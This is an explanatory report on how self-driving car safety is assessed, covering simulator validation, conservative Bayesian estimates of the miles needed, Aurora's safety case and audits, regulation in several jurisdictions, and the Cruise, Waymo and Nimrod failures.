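Zhao and colleagues propose formally comparing simulated results with real ones. In their made-up example, engineers record 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated scenarios (2.25 per cent). They want 95 per cent confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points.

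1. The first calculation gives only 83 per cent, so the simulator fails.
2. The engineers double the number of simulated runs, which raises the figure to 91 per cent.
3. They improve the simulator. It now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9 per cent, and just passes.
4. They run it 50,000 times and get a near-miss rate between 2.7 and 3.0 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The narrow range in the last result applies only to the simulator. The engineers have accepted a difference of up to 2 percentage points between the simulated and real rates, so the real rate could be almost 5 per cent, however many more simulations they run. Similar rates can also come from different failures. For example, the simulated car might have its near misses at junctions and the real one at pedestrian crossings.

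Crashes are harder to compare than near misses. A good car will probably not crash in 500 real scenarios, and it probably won't crash in a simulator that is much too easy either, so the two sets of results will appear to match. Zhao and colleagues say that developers then need other evidence, such as the quality of the physical models and of the simulator's development. They also point out that a simulated crash that could never happen wastes engineers' time, while a real danger that the simulator leaves out could kill someone.

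Developers can estimate average performance more precisely from a small number of real tests by repeating each one in the simulator. Suppose the space a car leaves in front of a dummy varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 2 m. After 100 track tests, the standard error of the average is 0.2 m. If the simulator usually comes close to the track result for the same scenario, the difference between them varies much less, perhaps with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The engineers can then take the average from many thousands of simulations and correct it by the average difference in the 100 pairs. This reduces the standard error to about 0.05 m, which would otherwise take 1,600 track tests. How many track tests this saves depends on how closely the simulator follows reality from one scenario to the next, which the engineers can estimate from the pairs.

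Comparing paired real and simulated tests works well for stopping distances, which engineers can measure in every test. But if neither the real car nor the simulated one crashes in any of 100 pairs, the measured difference in crashes is zero, and the engineers learn very little about how well the simulator predicts crashes.

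## Are virtual testing and a million miles together enough?

It depends on the claim. Virtual testing and a million clean miles can support a limit on how often common failures happen, but they are far too little evidence for a claim about deaths. Whether they can support a claim about crashes depends on how much confidence the virtual tests and the rest of the safety case justified before the road test began. An assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference to combine that confidence with the road results and work out whether they are enough.

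### How the method works

In an ordinary Bayesian calculation, an assessor gives a probability to every possible failure rate and then updates these probabilities with the test results. Nobody can justify that much detail. If the test produces plenty of failures, the invented details do little harm, but if it produces none, they can largely determine the answer. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues adapted a more cautious method, already applied to nuclear protection systems, to self-driving cars. The assessor supplies only three figures:

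- the goal, *ε*, which is the failure rate the engineers aimed for
- the prior confidence, *θ*, which is the probability that the car's true rate is at or below the goal
- a floor, which is a rate that no car could beat, for example because any tyre can burst.

The assessor then chooses a limit to claim, *p*, which is higher than the goal. Many detailed sets of beliefs fit the three figures, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the limit. After *n* miles without an event, the confidence that the true rate is at or below *p* is at least:

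θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the least favourable case, a car that meets its goal only just does so, and a car that misses it is just over the limit, because a much more dangerous car would probably have had an accident during the test. The floor matters only once an event has occurred.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to deaths. They set the limit at the 2013 rate for American human drivers, one death in 92 million miles, and the goal at a hundred times better, one in 9.2 billion. To be 95 per cent confident that its car is at least as safe as human drivers, a developer needs 69 million miles without a death if its prior confidence is 0.9, and 476 million if it is 0.1. The RAND study's classical calculation gives 275 million, regardless of prior confidence.

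Solving the formula for the distance shows where these figures come from:

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

The 19 represents odds of 19 to 1, or 95 per cent. For θ = 0.9, the logarithm is 0.747, and dividing by 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles. In this example, the method requires fewer miles than the classical calculation only if the prior confidence is above about one half. No amount of driving can support a limit stricter than the goal under this method, because the assessor has stated no belief about how likely such low rates are.

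### What a clean million miles adds

If 900 of 1,000 car designs just meet the goal for deaths and the other 100 are just over the human rate, the prior confidence that a design is good is 0.9. After each design has driven a million miles, about 900 of the good ones and 99 of the bad ones still have a clean record. The good designs now make up 90.1 per cent of those with clean records, compared with 90 per cent before. To finish at 95 per cent confidence, the developer would have to start at 94.95 per cent, so almost all of that confidence must come from the rest of the safety case.

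A million miles adds much more to a claim about crashes. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) puts the American average at one police-reported crash every 530,000 miles. Suppose the developer aims for a third of that rate, which is close to the reduction the IIHS found for Waymo. Of the 900 good designs, 480 would then get through a million miles without a crash, and so would 15 of the 100 bad ones. A million miles without a crash therefore raises confidence from 90 to 97 per cent.

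The table adds a third claim, about a more common failure, such as stopping for no reason and blocking a junction. The three columns under θ show the confidence after a million miles without a failure.

| Claim | Goal | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 | Prior confidence needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one death in 92 million miles | One in 9.2 billion | 10.1% | 50.3% | 90.1% | 94.95% |
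| At most one police-reported crash in 530,000 miles | One in 1.6 million | 28% | 78% | 97% | 84% |
| At most one failure in 100,000 miles | One in 10 million | 99.95% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 0.1% |

A car just over the limit in the last row would average ten failures in a million miles, and its chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. A million miles without a failure is therefore such strong evidence for that limit that the prior confidence hardly matters. For deaths, the road test adds almost nothing. Combining virtual testing with a million miles is most useful for claims like the one about crashes, which neither could easily support alone.

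The prior confidence needed also depends on the benchmark. If the developer compared its car with human drivers in the four areas that the IIHS studied, who crash about twice as often, and again aimed for a third of their rate, a prior confidence of 56 per cent would be enough.

Some autonomous machines have much easier targets. Zhao and colleagues cite industrial or farm vehicles on restricted sites, with a limit of one failure in 1,000 miles and a goal of one in 10,000. With a prior confidence of 0.9, about 830 miles without a failure are enough, while the classical calculation requires 3,000.

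### Confidence in a limit is not the same as low risk

An assessor can be 90 per cent confident that a car is safer than human drivers and still expect it to kill more people than they do. This can happen if the assessor sees a 10 per cent chance that the car is extremely dangerous. Zhao and colleagues warn that the least favourable beliefs for one question can give a dangerously optimistic answer to another.

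For example, with a prior confidence of 0.9, the beliefs behind the table give an expected death rate of about a ninth of the human rate after a million miles without a death. But those beliefs assume that a bad car is only just worse than a human driver. A car that kills someone every million miles on average would still have more than a one-in-three chance of finishing the test without a death, and allowing for such cars raises the expected rate to as much as 3.6 times the human rate.

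This upper figure falls roughly in proportion to the distance driven, so about 3.6 million clean miles would bring it to the human rate. A regulator that judges by the expected number of deaths therefore needs far less driving than one that wants 95 per cent confidence that the limit is met, which takes 69 million miles. Both regulators must still accept the prior confidence of 0.9.

Zhao and colleagues also wanted to extend the method to estimate a car's chance of getting through a fixed period without a death, which would suit a gradual release. Under the same assumptions, a car with a clean million miles has at least a 97.4 per cent chance of driving the next million without killing anyone. That could help a regulator decide whether to allow another million miles, but it doesn't show that the car is as safe as a human driver, whose chance would be 98.9 per cent.

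### After a crash or a death

All these figures assume a test without crashes, but a car that exactly meets the crash goal has a 47 per cent chance of crashing at least once in a million miles. After a crash, the least favourable assumption becomes that any car meeting the goal is almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever crash, so the crash is strong evidence that the tested car does not meet the goal.

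Zhao and colleagues set the floor at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, which is about 11 million times better than human drivers. With that floor, a single death raises the distance needed to show that the vehicles match human drivers from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. A floor of one death in 100 billion miles would reduce this to about 710 million. The assessor therefore has to justify the floor as carefully as the prior confidence, even though the floor makes no difference until a death occurs.

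The conservative method becomes even stricter as events accumulate. Zhao and colleagues compared several methods after 43 deaths, using a limit 20 per cent below the human death rate. Two ordinary Bayesian calculations required a little over 6 billion miles in total, while the conservative one required 79 billion. The conservative method still allowed for the possibility that a good car is almost perfect, which few people would believe after 43 deaths. An assessor who can justify a more realistic belief can add it to the calculation, which then requires fewer miles.

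A realistic floor for crashes is much higher, because other drivers will sometimes hit even a perfect car. If no car could do better than one crash in 10 million miles, a single crash in the million-mile test would lower confidence from 90 to 74 per cent. With the floor of one in 10¹⁵, it would fall almost to zero.

The developer may not be able to make up for an accident by driving further. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that a death may force a redesign, which could make the earlier data obsolete. The extra miles also put people at risk. Morton and colleagues considered a developer whose record was worse than the limit and who wanted to show with 95 per cent confidence, in one more round of tests, that the car was safe. The tests were worthwhile only if the developer valued success at least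 1,800 times as much as avoiding one hazardous event.

### Are smoother beliefs better?

Morton and colleagues use a less severe method. They represent the assessor's beliefs as a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that is easy to update after each test. Simulation supplies the curve's average, and a wider spread means the assessor trusts the simulation less. A good simulation result can reduce the road testing required. In the cases they studied at 95 per cent confidence or more, a result worse than the limit always increased the testing required, and so did some results slightly better than the limit.

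The curve can also add beliefs the assessor never intended. Suppose simulation predicts half the human crash rate. On a scale where the human rate is 1, an assessor who trusts this prediction fairly well chooses a variance of 0.1, and another who trusts it much less chooses 0.5. After a million miles without a crash, the first is 98.3 per cent confident that the car crashes less than human drivers, and the second is 98.4 per cent confident. The assessor with less trust ends up slightly more confident because widening this curve while keeping the same average also puts more weight on rates close to zero.

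The conservative method avoids such accidents, but its answer is only as reliable as the prior confidence put into it. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues still described finding suitable prior beliefs for self-driving cars, and turning them into probabilities of failure, as an open problem. Like the classical calculation, the method also treats each mile as independent, and in 2020 Zhao and colleagues left failures that come in clusters to future work.

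### New versions and new cities

An update changes the car, and a move to another city changes the roads. For these cases, Zhao and colleagues add another figure, *φ*, which is the probability that the new version, or the same car in the new city, is no more dangerous than before. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, just enough to support the claim that it matches human drivers. To support the same claim in a second city, it needs these further miles without a death:

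| Confidence that the car is no more dangerous in the second city | Further miles needed there |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million (177 million by their formula) |

With 80 per cent confidence, the developer needs more miles in the second city than it needed in the first. This is because the assessor was already 90 per cent confident that the car met its goal in the first city, but has stated only that the car is probably no worse in the second. If the evidence behind the original 90 per cent also applies in the second city, the developer should use it there and start afresh, which takes only 69 million miles.

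More miles in the first city help up to a point. With 99 per cent confidence that the second city is no worse, about 93 million clean miles in the first would make further testing unnecessary. But if the first city's record is extraordinarily good, the testing required in the second rises again, because the least favourable explanation is that the first city was unusually easy and its record is weak evidence about the second.

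For the crash claim, a million miles without a crash rem, in effect, enough evidence after about one update. With a prior confidence of 90 per cent, confidence in the original version reached 97 per cent. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that an update made the car no worse, confidence in the new version is 95 per cent without any new driving. After a second such update, it is 93 per cent. If the assessor is only 95 per cent sure about the first update, confidence falls to 87 per cent after that update alone.

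Other industries use similar arguments. European railway engineers show that a new system is "globally at least equivalent" to an old one, and medical device makers argue for "substantial equivalence". For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting the comparison with accelerated simulation and a library of tests that every version must pass. Virtual testing may be better suited to comparing versions than to measuring a crash rate. If the simulated brakes are slightly too good, both versions look safer than they are, and the error partly cancels out. But if the simulator doesn't include horses, it can't reveal that the new version no longer recognises them.

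### Can virtual testing justify the prior confidence?

The prior confidence has to come from evidence other than the road miles in the formula. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the share of similar past systems that engineers verified in the same way and that turned out to meet the goal. No fleet has driven far enough to show whether it meets the goal for deaths, which is one in 9.2 billion miles. Waymo's fleet had driven 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. A fleet that exactly met the goal for crashes would have had about 170 over that distance, which is enough to measure its crash rate fairly well.

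The developer can also point to a safety monitor that doesn't use machine learning. If the monitor prevents most accidents, it is probably the best reason for high prior confidence, which failure-free simulation can then strengthen.

Simulation alone could in principle provide enough miles. About 21 billion simulated miles without a death would give 90 per cent confidence, in the classical sense, that the simulated car meets the goal for deaths. If accelerated testing gave a thousandfold speed-up, 21 million would be enough. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles when Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020. The difficulty is in showing that results for the simulated car also hold for the real one.

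Suppose the simulated results are flawless, but the assessor is only 80 per cent sure that the simulator is realistic enough for them to count. Without other evidence, prior confidence can't exceed 80 per cent, however many simulations the developer runs. After a million miles on the road without a crash, confidence in the crash claim is 93.4 per cent, just short of the target. With 85 per cent trust in the simulator, confidence would reach 95.2 per cent. The claim about deaths would require almost 95 per cent trust in how the simulator represents the rarest accidents, which are the hardest part to check.

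Some hazards may appear in neither the simulator nor the road test. Suppose a kind of roadworks that nobody simulated causes a crash once every 5 million miles. There is an 82 per cent chance that a million miles of driving will not reveal it. The hazard adds only 0.2 crashes per million miles, about a tenth of the human rate, so the crash claim could still be true. But if one in ten of these crashes is fatal, this hazard alone causes one death every 50 million miles, nearly twice the human rate.

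### Why simulated and real miles do not add up

Adding simulated miles to real ones assumes that the death rate is the same in both, and more runs can't remove a simulator's bias. Ten billion simulated miles and a million real ones, all without a death, would limit the death rate to about a thirty-sixth of the human rate only if that assumption held.

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues suggested that developers could eventually treat the simulator as an earlier system and argue that the real car is no more dangerous than the simulated one. The method for two cities illustrates what this might achieve. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the simulated car meets the goal for deaths, and 95 per cent confident that the real car is no more dangerous. Suppose also that the real car has driven a million miles without a death.

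| Simulated miles without a death | Confidence that the real car matches human drivers |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 91.0% |
| 1 billion | 93.9% |
| 10 billion | 85.2% |

Confidence never reaches 95 per cent, and very long simulations reduce it. A car that exactly met the goal would have only about a one-in-three chance of driving 10 billion simulated miles without a death, but a simulator that is far too easy would produce that result almost every time. A perfect record therefore gives the assessor more reason to suspect the simulator, so the developer should work on checking the simulator instead of running it for longer.

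### Using the million miles to check the simulator

Checking the simulator is the best use of the million miles. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues list validating test and simulation results among the purposes of a million-mile road test. The developer records the simulator's predictions before the test begins, then compares them with what happens on the road.

If the simulator predicts that the car will have to brake hard once every 10,000 miles, this should happen about 100 times in a million. Chance alone would usually produce between 80 and 120 events, so the test can check the prediction to within about 20 per cent. If the car brakes hard 150 times, the simulator is almost certainly wrong. The precision depends on how common the event is:

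| Predicted frequency | Expected in a million miles | Usual range if the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| Once every 1,000 miles | 1,000 | 938 to 1,062 |
| Once every 10,000 miles | 100 | 80 to 120 |
| Once every 100,000 miles | 10 | 4 to 17 |
| Once every million miles | 1 | 0 to 3 |
| Once every 92 million miles | 0.01 | 0 |

Disagreements between sensors can provide even more data. One of Bloomfield and colleagues' example claims is that an object detector contradicts the other sensors about twice per mile, which would give 2 million cases to compare with the simulation. Another is that sensor failures are independent. The calculation for the invented taxi relied on this when it assumed that the camera and the lidar would both miss only 1 in 1,000 pedestrians at night. If the taxi meets 100,000 pedestrians at night in a million miles, the two sensors should both miss about 100 of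 them. If dark clothing raises the rate to 1 in 100, both sensors will miss about 1,000, a difference far too large to be chance. Staff would have to review the recordings to count these pedestrians.

Checking that the simulator predicts common events correctly doesn't validate its prediction of how often those events lead to crashes. Suppose it correctly predicts the 100 cases of hard braking and also predicts that 1 in 1,000 will end in a crash. If none of the 100 real cases ends in a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is still 3 in 100, thirty times the prediction. Engineers can study the 100 cases to see whether the car reacted as it did in the simulation. A match would make the prediction about crashes more believable, but there are too few crashes on the road to confirm it.

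The developer must also avoid counting the same miles twice. If a million miles of driving helps show that the simulator is realistic, and the simulator then justifies the prior confidence, putting the same miles into the formula would exaggerate the result. One solution is to use the first half of the miles to check the simulator and the second half in the formula. In the crash example, this raises the prior confidence needed from 84 to 91 per cent. That is a considerable increase, but a simulator that has passed a check against real driving may justify it.

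Zhao and colleagues recommend continuing to compare the simulator with road data after launch and reassessing it if the two stop matching. An event predicted once per million miles should occur about 100 times in 100 million miles, so the developer can check predictions about events that were too rare to check in the original test. The developer won't have this evidence when deciding whether to launch, but can use it when deciding whether to expand the service.

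### Which claims does the evidence support?

The table assumes that the same software drove all million miles without a relevant event, on roads like those in the planned service.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Events that the simulator predicts at least once every 10,000 miles happen about as often as predicted | Supported, if the counts match | The road test can check these predictions to within about 20 per cent |
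| The car has at most one failure of a given kind in 100,000 miles | Supported | Even a prior confidence of 10 per cent rises to 99.95 per cent |
| The car has fewer police-reported crashes than the average human driver | Partly supported | The developer needs about 84 per cent prior confidence, and a single crash can undo the argument |
| The crash claim still holds after an update or in a new city | Partly supported | With a prior confidence of 90 per cent, the assessor must be about 99 per cent sure that the change made the car no more dangerous |
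| The car will drive its next million miles without a death | Partly supported | With a prior confidence of 90 per cent, the chance is at least 97.4 per cent, but an average human driver would do slightly better |
| The car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers | Unsupported | The miles raise confidence only from 90 to 90.1 per cent |
| The car causes a hundred times fewer deaths than human drivers | Unsupported | The million miles are far too few to test a rate of one death in 9.2 billion miles |
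| No serious hazard is missing from both the simulator and the road test | Unsupported | A hazard that appears once every 5 million miles has an 82 per cent chance of staying hidden |

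## How do developers and regulators use safety cases, and do they work?

Aurora began running trucks without drivers in Texas in April 2025 after using its own safety case to decide that the evidence was good enough. Neither the state nor the federal government had to approve the launch.

### How Aurora decided to launch

Aurora (2024) counted 460 claims in its safety case. In Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations*, the company describes four steps for "closing" each one:

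1. Staff decide early on what evidence would satisfy the claim.
2. Teams from across the company collect that evidence, such as road results, simulations or the design of backup brakes.
3. Safety case leads, who are also Aurora employees, assess the evidence and can ask for more.
4. Once the evidence meets the agreed standard, the claim is closed.

The first step is valuable because it makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result. But Aurora's employees both set the standard and judge whether the evidence meets it.

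Aurora also published a progress score, a weighted measure of how much of the case was complete. It stood at 97 per cent at the end of October 2024 and reached 100 per cent in April 2025. Aurora didn't publish the weights, but if all 460 claims counted equally, about 14 would still have been open at 97 per cent. Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) mentions that the last claims to close concerned the software and the truck itself. The score measures how much of the planned work Aurora has finished, and an outsider can't convert it into a crash rate.

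A score of 100 per cent doesn't mean that every requirement passed its tests. According to Aurora's Driverless Safety Report, when a requirement fails, the company's Safety Review Board can have the problem fixed, have the risk reduced, or accept the risk. The report doesn't list the risks the board accepted.

The board consists of senior leaders from departments such as software, hardware and operations, and it reviews every release decision. Chris Urmson, the chief executive, is ultimately accountable for safety. The release process also covers commercial performance and legal and business considerations. Aurora has an outside advisory board that includes former heads of NHTSA and the IIHS. It meets monthly but only gives advice.

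The safety case that Aurora closed in April covered only one route, between Dallas and Houston, in daytime and clear weather, with two types of trailer. Regular driverless trips began on 27 April, and by early May Aurora was scheduling two trucks a day. It planned to validate driving at night and in rain later in the year.

Aurora published its list of claims and a general description of its methods, but not the evidence for each claim or the performance it required for launch. It briefed federal and state officials confidentially, so they may know more than the public.

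One of the few test results in the Driverless Safety Report comes from fatal crashes involving heavy trucks on the launch route between 2018 and 2022. Engineers recreated the 29 crashes in which Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and concluded that it would have prevented all of them. This is encouraging, but even if the 29 were a random sample, the system could still fail to prevent up to about 10 per cent of similar crashes. The test also can't reveal crashes that the software would cause but human drivers avoid.

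Less than three weeks after the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. Urmson (2025), in *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, wrote that the truck manufacturer PACCAR had asked for this because of "certain prototype parts" in its vehicles. The person would only observe while the software still did all the driving. Urmson was confident that the truck didn't need an observer, and cited 2.7 million tests covering nearly 10,000 requirements. He didn't identify the parts, and PACCAR declined to comment, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025).

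Outsiders therefore can't tell whether PACCAR had found a weakness in the safety case or was more cautious. The number of tests doesn't help, because an average of 270 tests per requirement could still leave out the failure that worried PACCAR. Two companies with access to the truck's design disagreed about whether it needed an observer, even after Aurora had closed its safety case.

Aurora later completed a new safety case for its second generation of trucks, which run without an observer. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reports that PACCAR and Volvo had not yet fully approved running their trucks without one. By the end of June 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles. Even with no crashes, the 95 per cent upper bound on the crash rate would be about 7 per million miles, so Aurora's decision still depended mostly on other evidence.

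### What outside auditors check

An audit can cover the company's procedures, the argument in its safety case, or the vehicle's actual performance. A good result in one doesn't show that the other two are adequate.

In 2024 Aurora hired the testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its safety management system, the procedures for finding, reporting and dealing with risks. Over two months, the auditors read documents and interviewed Urmson, safety managers and randomly chosen employees. Aurora reports that the auditors found the system effective and that it exceeded industry guidance. Auditors doing this kind of review might learn that employees are afraid to report problems, but they wouldn't find out if a camera misses pedestrians at night.

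The American safety company Edge Case reviewed the safety case itself in 2026, about a year after the launch. It examined the structure of the whole case and the evidence for a sample of claims of its own choosing, and compared them with standards such as UL 4600. After three months, it concluded that the case was well structured and actively maintained.

The size of the sample matters, but Edge Case's announcement doesn't give it. If 5 of 460 claims had bad evidence and an auditor checked 46 at random, the auditor would have only a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. Checking the claims whose failure would do the most harm would be more useful, though small mistakes in the other claims could still go unnoticed.

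Edge Case's independence is also open to question, because Aurora hired the firm and Urmson sits on its board. Edge Case says he doesn't choose its projects or influence its reports. Publishing the full audit, including any faults and how Aurora fixed them, would let readers judge the work themselves.

Other developers also make the final decision internally. The robotaxi company Motional (2026) has a Safety Review Board of company leaders, who consider evidence from public roads, test tracks and simulation. Employees can raise safety concerns anonymously. Waymo's Safety Board has a similar role. Gatik, which runs autonomous trucks between warehouses and similar sites, had an outside auditor validate parts of its safety case, according to Axios' *How safe is safe enough?*.

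Business partners sometimes have more power than auditors. PACCAR got an observer into the driver's seat by asking for one. Uber's *2025 Safety Guidelines for Autonomous Mobility and Delivery Providers* (2025) include an appendix on testing before driverless operation. Uber can refuse to offer a developer's cars to its customers, whereas an auditor hired by the developer can usually only write a critical report. But partners also benefit commercially from a launch, so they can't replace a regulator.

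### Who must submit a safety case?

The answer depends on where the vehicle will drive. The table shows the main duties and marks the measures that are not yet in force.

| Rules | Submission | Audit and testing | Reports after launch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving | The manufacturer gives a safety case to the approval authority | The authority assesses safety management and evidence from simulation, tracks and roads | The manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports to the authority | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |
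| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The manufacturer gives the approval authority a file on the system, its hazards and its safety measures | The authority audits safety management and has the vehicle tested | The manufacturer reports safety problems and general performance | In force, amended in 2026 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The developer applies to the government for authorisation | Further regulations set the details | Companies must share safety information, and government inspectors can investigate incidents | Passed, with the full scheme planned for late 2027 |
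| US federal rules | Nobody has to submit a safety case | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles | Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA | In force |
| California's vehicle rules | The developer applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles for a permit | The developer tests the vehicle and certifies that it is ready | Companies must report collisions | Permits for driverless cars since 2018; a 2025 draft added a safety case |

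The UN regulation makes the safety case central to approval. It applies to cars, buses and lorries, and will be UN Regulation No. 185. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft rules, notes that they don't prescribe a single performance figure. Manufacturers can therefore choose evidence that suits their vehicles, but two authorities could demand very different amounts of it.

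Official guidance should reduce these differences. It was still a draft after a workshop in the spring, with a revised version due in September (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The UN working group also put safety case requirements and in-service reporting on its list of future work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The FIA, the international motoring federation, described the UN rules as the beginning of a framework rather than definitive proof that the technology is safe (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

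According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the parallel UN text for countries where the government does not approve new vehicles also calls for a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after launch. National law in those countries would have to determine whether an official reads the case before launch, after an accident or not at all.

The EU's existing procedure requires much of the same material, though the manufacturer doesn't have to call it a safety case. The approval authority can refuse permission before the vehicle goes on sale, which NHTSA can't do. Britain plans to give its government the same power. Until the full British scheme begins, developers can run trials under existing law, and the government asks them in its code of practice to write a safety case first. The code is guidance, so ignoring it isn't an offence in itself.

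In the United States, NHTSA encourages developers to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment that covers twelve topics. Aurora's Driverless Safety Report is one example. Axios found that these assessments vary greatly in rigour and that some "read like marketing brochures". In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which developers would give the agency more information and have independent assessors examine their safety cases.

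NHTSA can investigate after a vehicle is on the road, but this takes time. In March 2023, it began examining the data that the robotaxi company Zoox had used to certify 64 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) shows that it closed the inquiry 29 months later, after granting Zoox an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles. NHTSA's investigation of 22 incidents involving Waymo's cars took 14 months. Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025) reports that 17 were collisions and that none caused a reported injury.

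Developers also use voluntary standards, which can become binding if a law or contract refers to them. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and lists many topics to consider. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate, so a developer that follows it may still need to justify its acceptance criteria.

The main ISO documents cover different aspects of vehicle safety. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems and requires a safety case for them. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Two documents are newer. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers automated driving as a whole, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to Aurora's *Guiding the Industry*, the company also contributed to a best practice for safety cases written by a consortium of American developers.

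### Cruise: the car moved when it should have stayed still

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers hired for Cruise's internal inquiry found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

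In November Cruise recalled 950 cars, telling NHTSA that after some collisions the software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. In a safety case, the failed claim would be that the car responds safely after a collision. It needs at least two side claims, both of which were false here: that the car can tell what kind of collision it has had, and that moving is safer than staying still.

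A good safety case could have caught this before launch. People can get trapped under human-driven vehicles too, so a reviewer could have asked how the car would check that nobody was underneath before it moved. The developer would then have needed either a sensor that could detect a person there or a rule that the car stay still. Aurora designed its trucks to stay still once they have stopped after a collision. This prevents the second movement, but only if the truck detects the collision and stops.

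Road testing would probably not have revealed the fault. Cruise estimated that, without a software change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The chance of driving a million miles without such a crash is therefore between 90 and 99 per cent. A simulator could easily create the situation, but only if someone thought of it or the scenario generator happened to produce it.

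Cruise also failed as an organisation. Its first written reports to NHTSA left out that the car had dragged the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits later that month, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

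One of Aurora's top-level claims is that the company is trustworthy, which matters because regulators often depend on a developer's own records. Even a well-written safety case can't ensure that managers tell the truth, and outside access to the original data and penalties for withholding it would help more. Britain's 2024 Act creates criminal offences for withholding safety information or giving false safety information, but the government can't use them until the scheme is in force.

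### Waymo: the cars passed stopped school buses

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing. Waymo's school bus recall of December 2025 covered more than 3,000 robotaxis. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. No injuries were reported.

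The failed claim was that the cars obey the rules around school buses. Unlike Cruise's accident, meeting a school bus is an ordinary situation that driving manuals cover. A developer could list the rules as requirements, simulate buses at different angles and distances, and confirm the results on a track. If the developer had done such tests, a reviewer should have asked whether they included partly hidden signs, wide roads and buses that had just stopped.

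A low crash rate would not have revealed the problem either, because a car can illegally pass hundreds of school buses before a child steps out. The developer needs to count violations as well as injuries. Waymo's release criteria already cover traffic rules, so this evidence would fit there.

The violations after the update also cast doubt on a second claim, that Waymo had fixed the problem. Retesting the cases that led to a complaint shows only that the software now handles those cases. To support the broader claim, the developer must test variations and then check what happens on real streets. In Austin, the evidence came from cameras on the buses. Developers could arrange to receive such records routinely instead of relying only on what their own cars detect.

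### Nimrod: the safety case itself was badly wrong

Investigators rarely publish a detailed examination of a failed safety case. The best-known exception concerns the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe and ignited.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case with the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. When BAE handed over the work, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly.

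According to Haddon-Cave, many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed. But those flights could not rule out a rare fire, and the aircraft had been modified since it entered service.

The Nimrod case had claims, documents and an outside reviewer, yet it gave people false confidence. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and easier for the people operating the aircraft to understand and use. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to encourage people to look for danger.

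### Do safety cases make systems safer?

No good comparison exists between similar products developed with and without safety cases. Accident statistics don't settle whether safety cases work, because governments usually change several things at once. When Britain introduced offshore safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster, for example, it also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator. Any later improvement could be due to either change.

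Studies of individual safety arguments show that experienced organisations make basic mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) examined three published arguments, two about European air traffic and one about a nuclear waste repository, and found faulty reasoning in all of them, such as evidence that didn't support the conclusion. These findings show that reviews can uncover errors, but not how often bad arguments lead to accidents. A system may be safe despite a bad argument, or have a fault that nobody thought of despite a good one.

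There is also little evidence about whether reviewers notice dangerous mistakes. The small trials that Graydon and Holloway found mostly concerned methods of calculating confidence. In the NASA report *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) found plausible reasons to expect benefits but little rigorous evidence of them.

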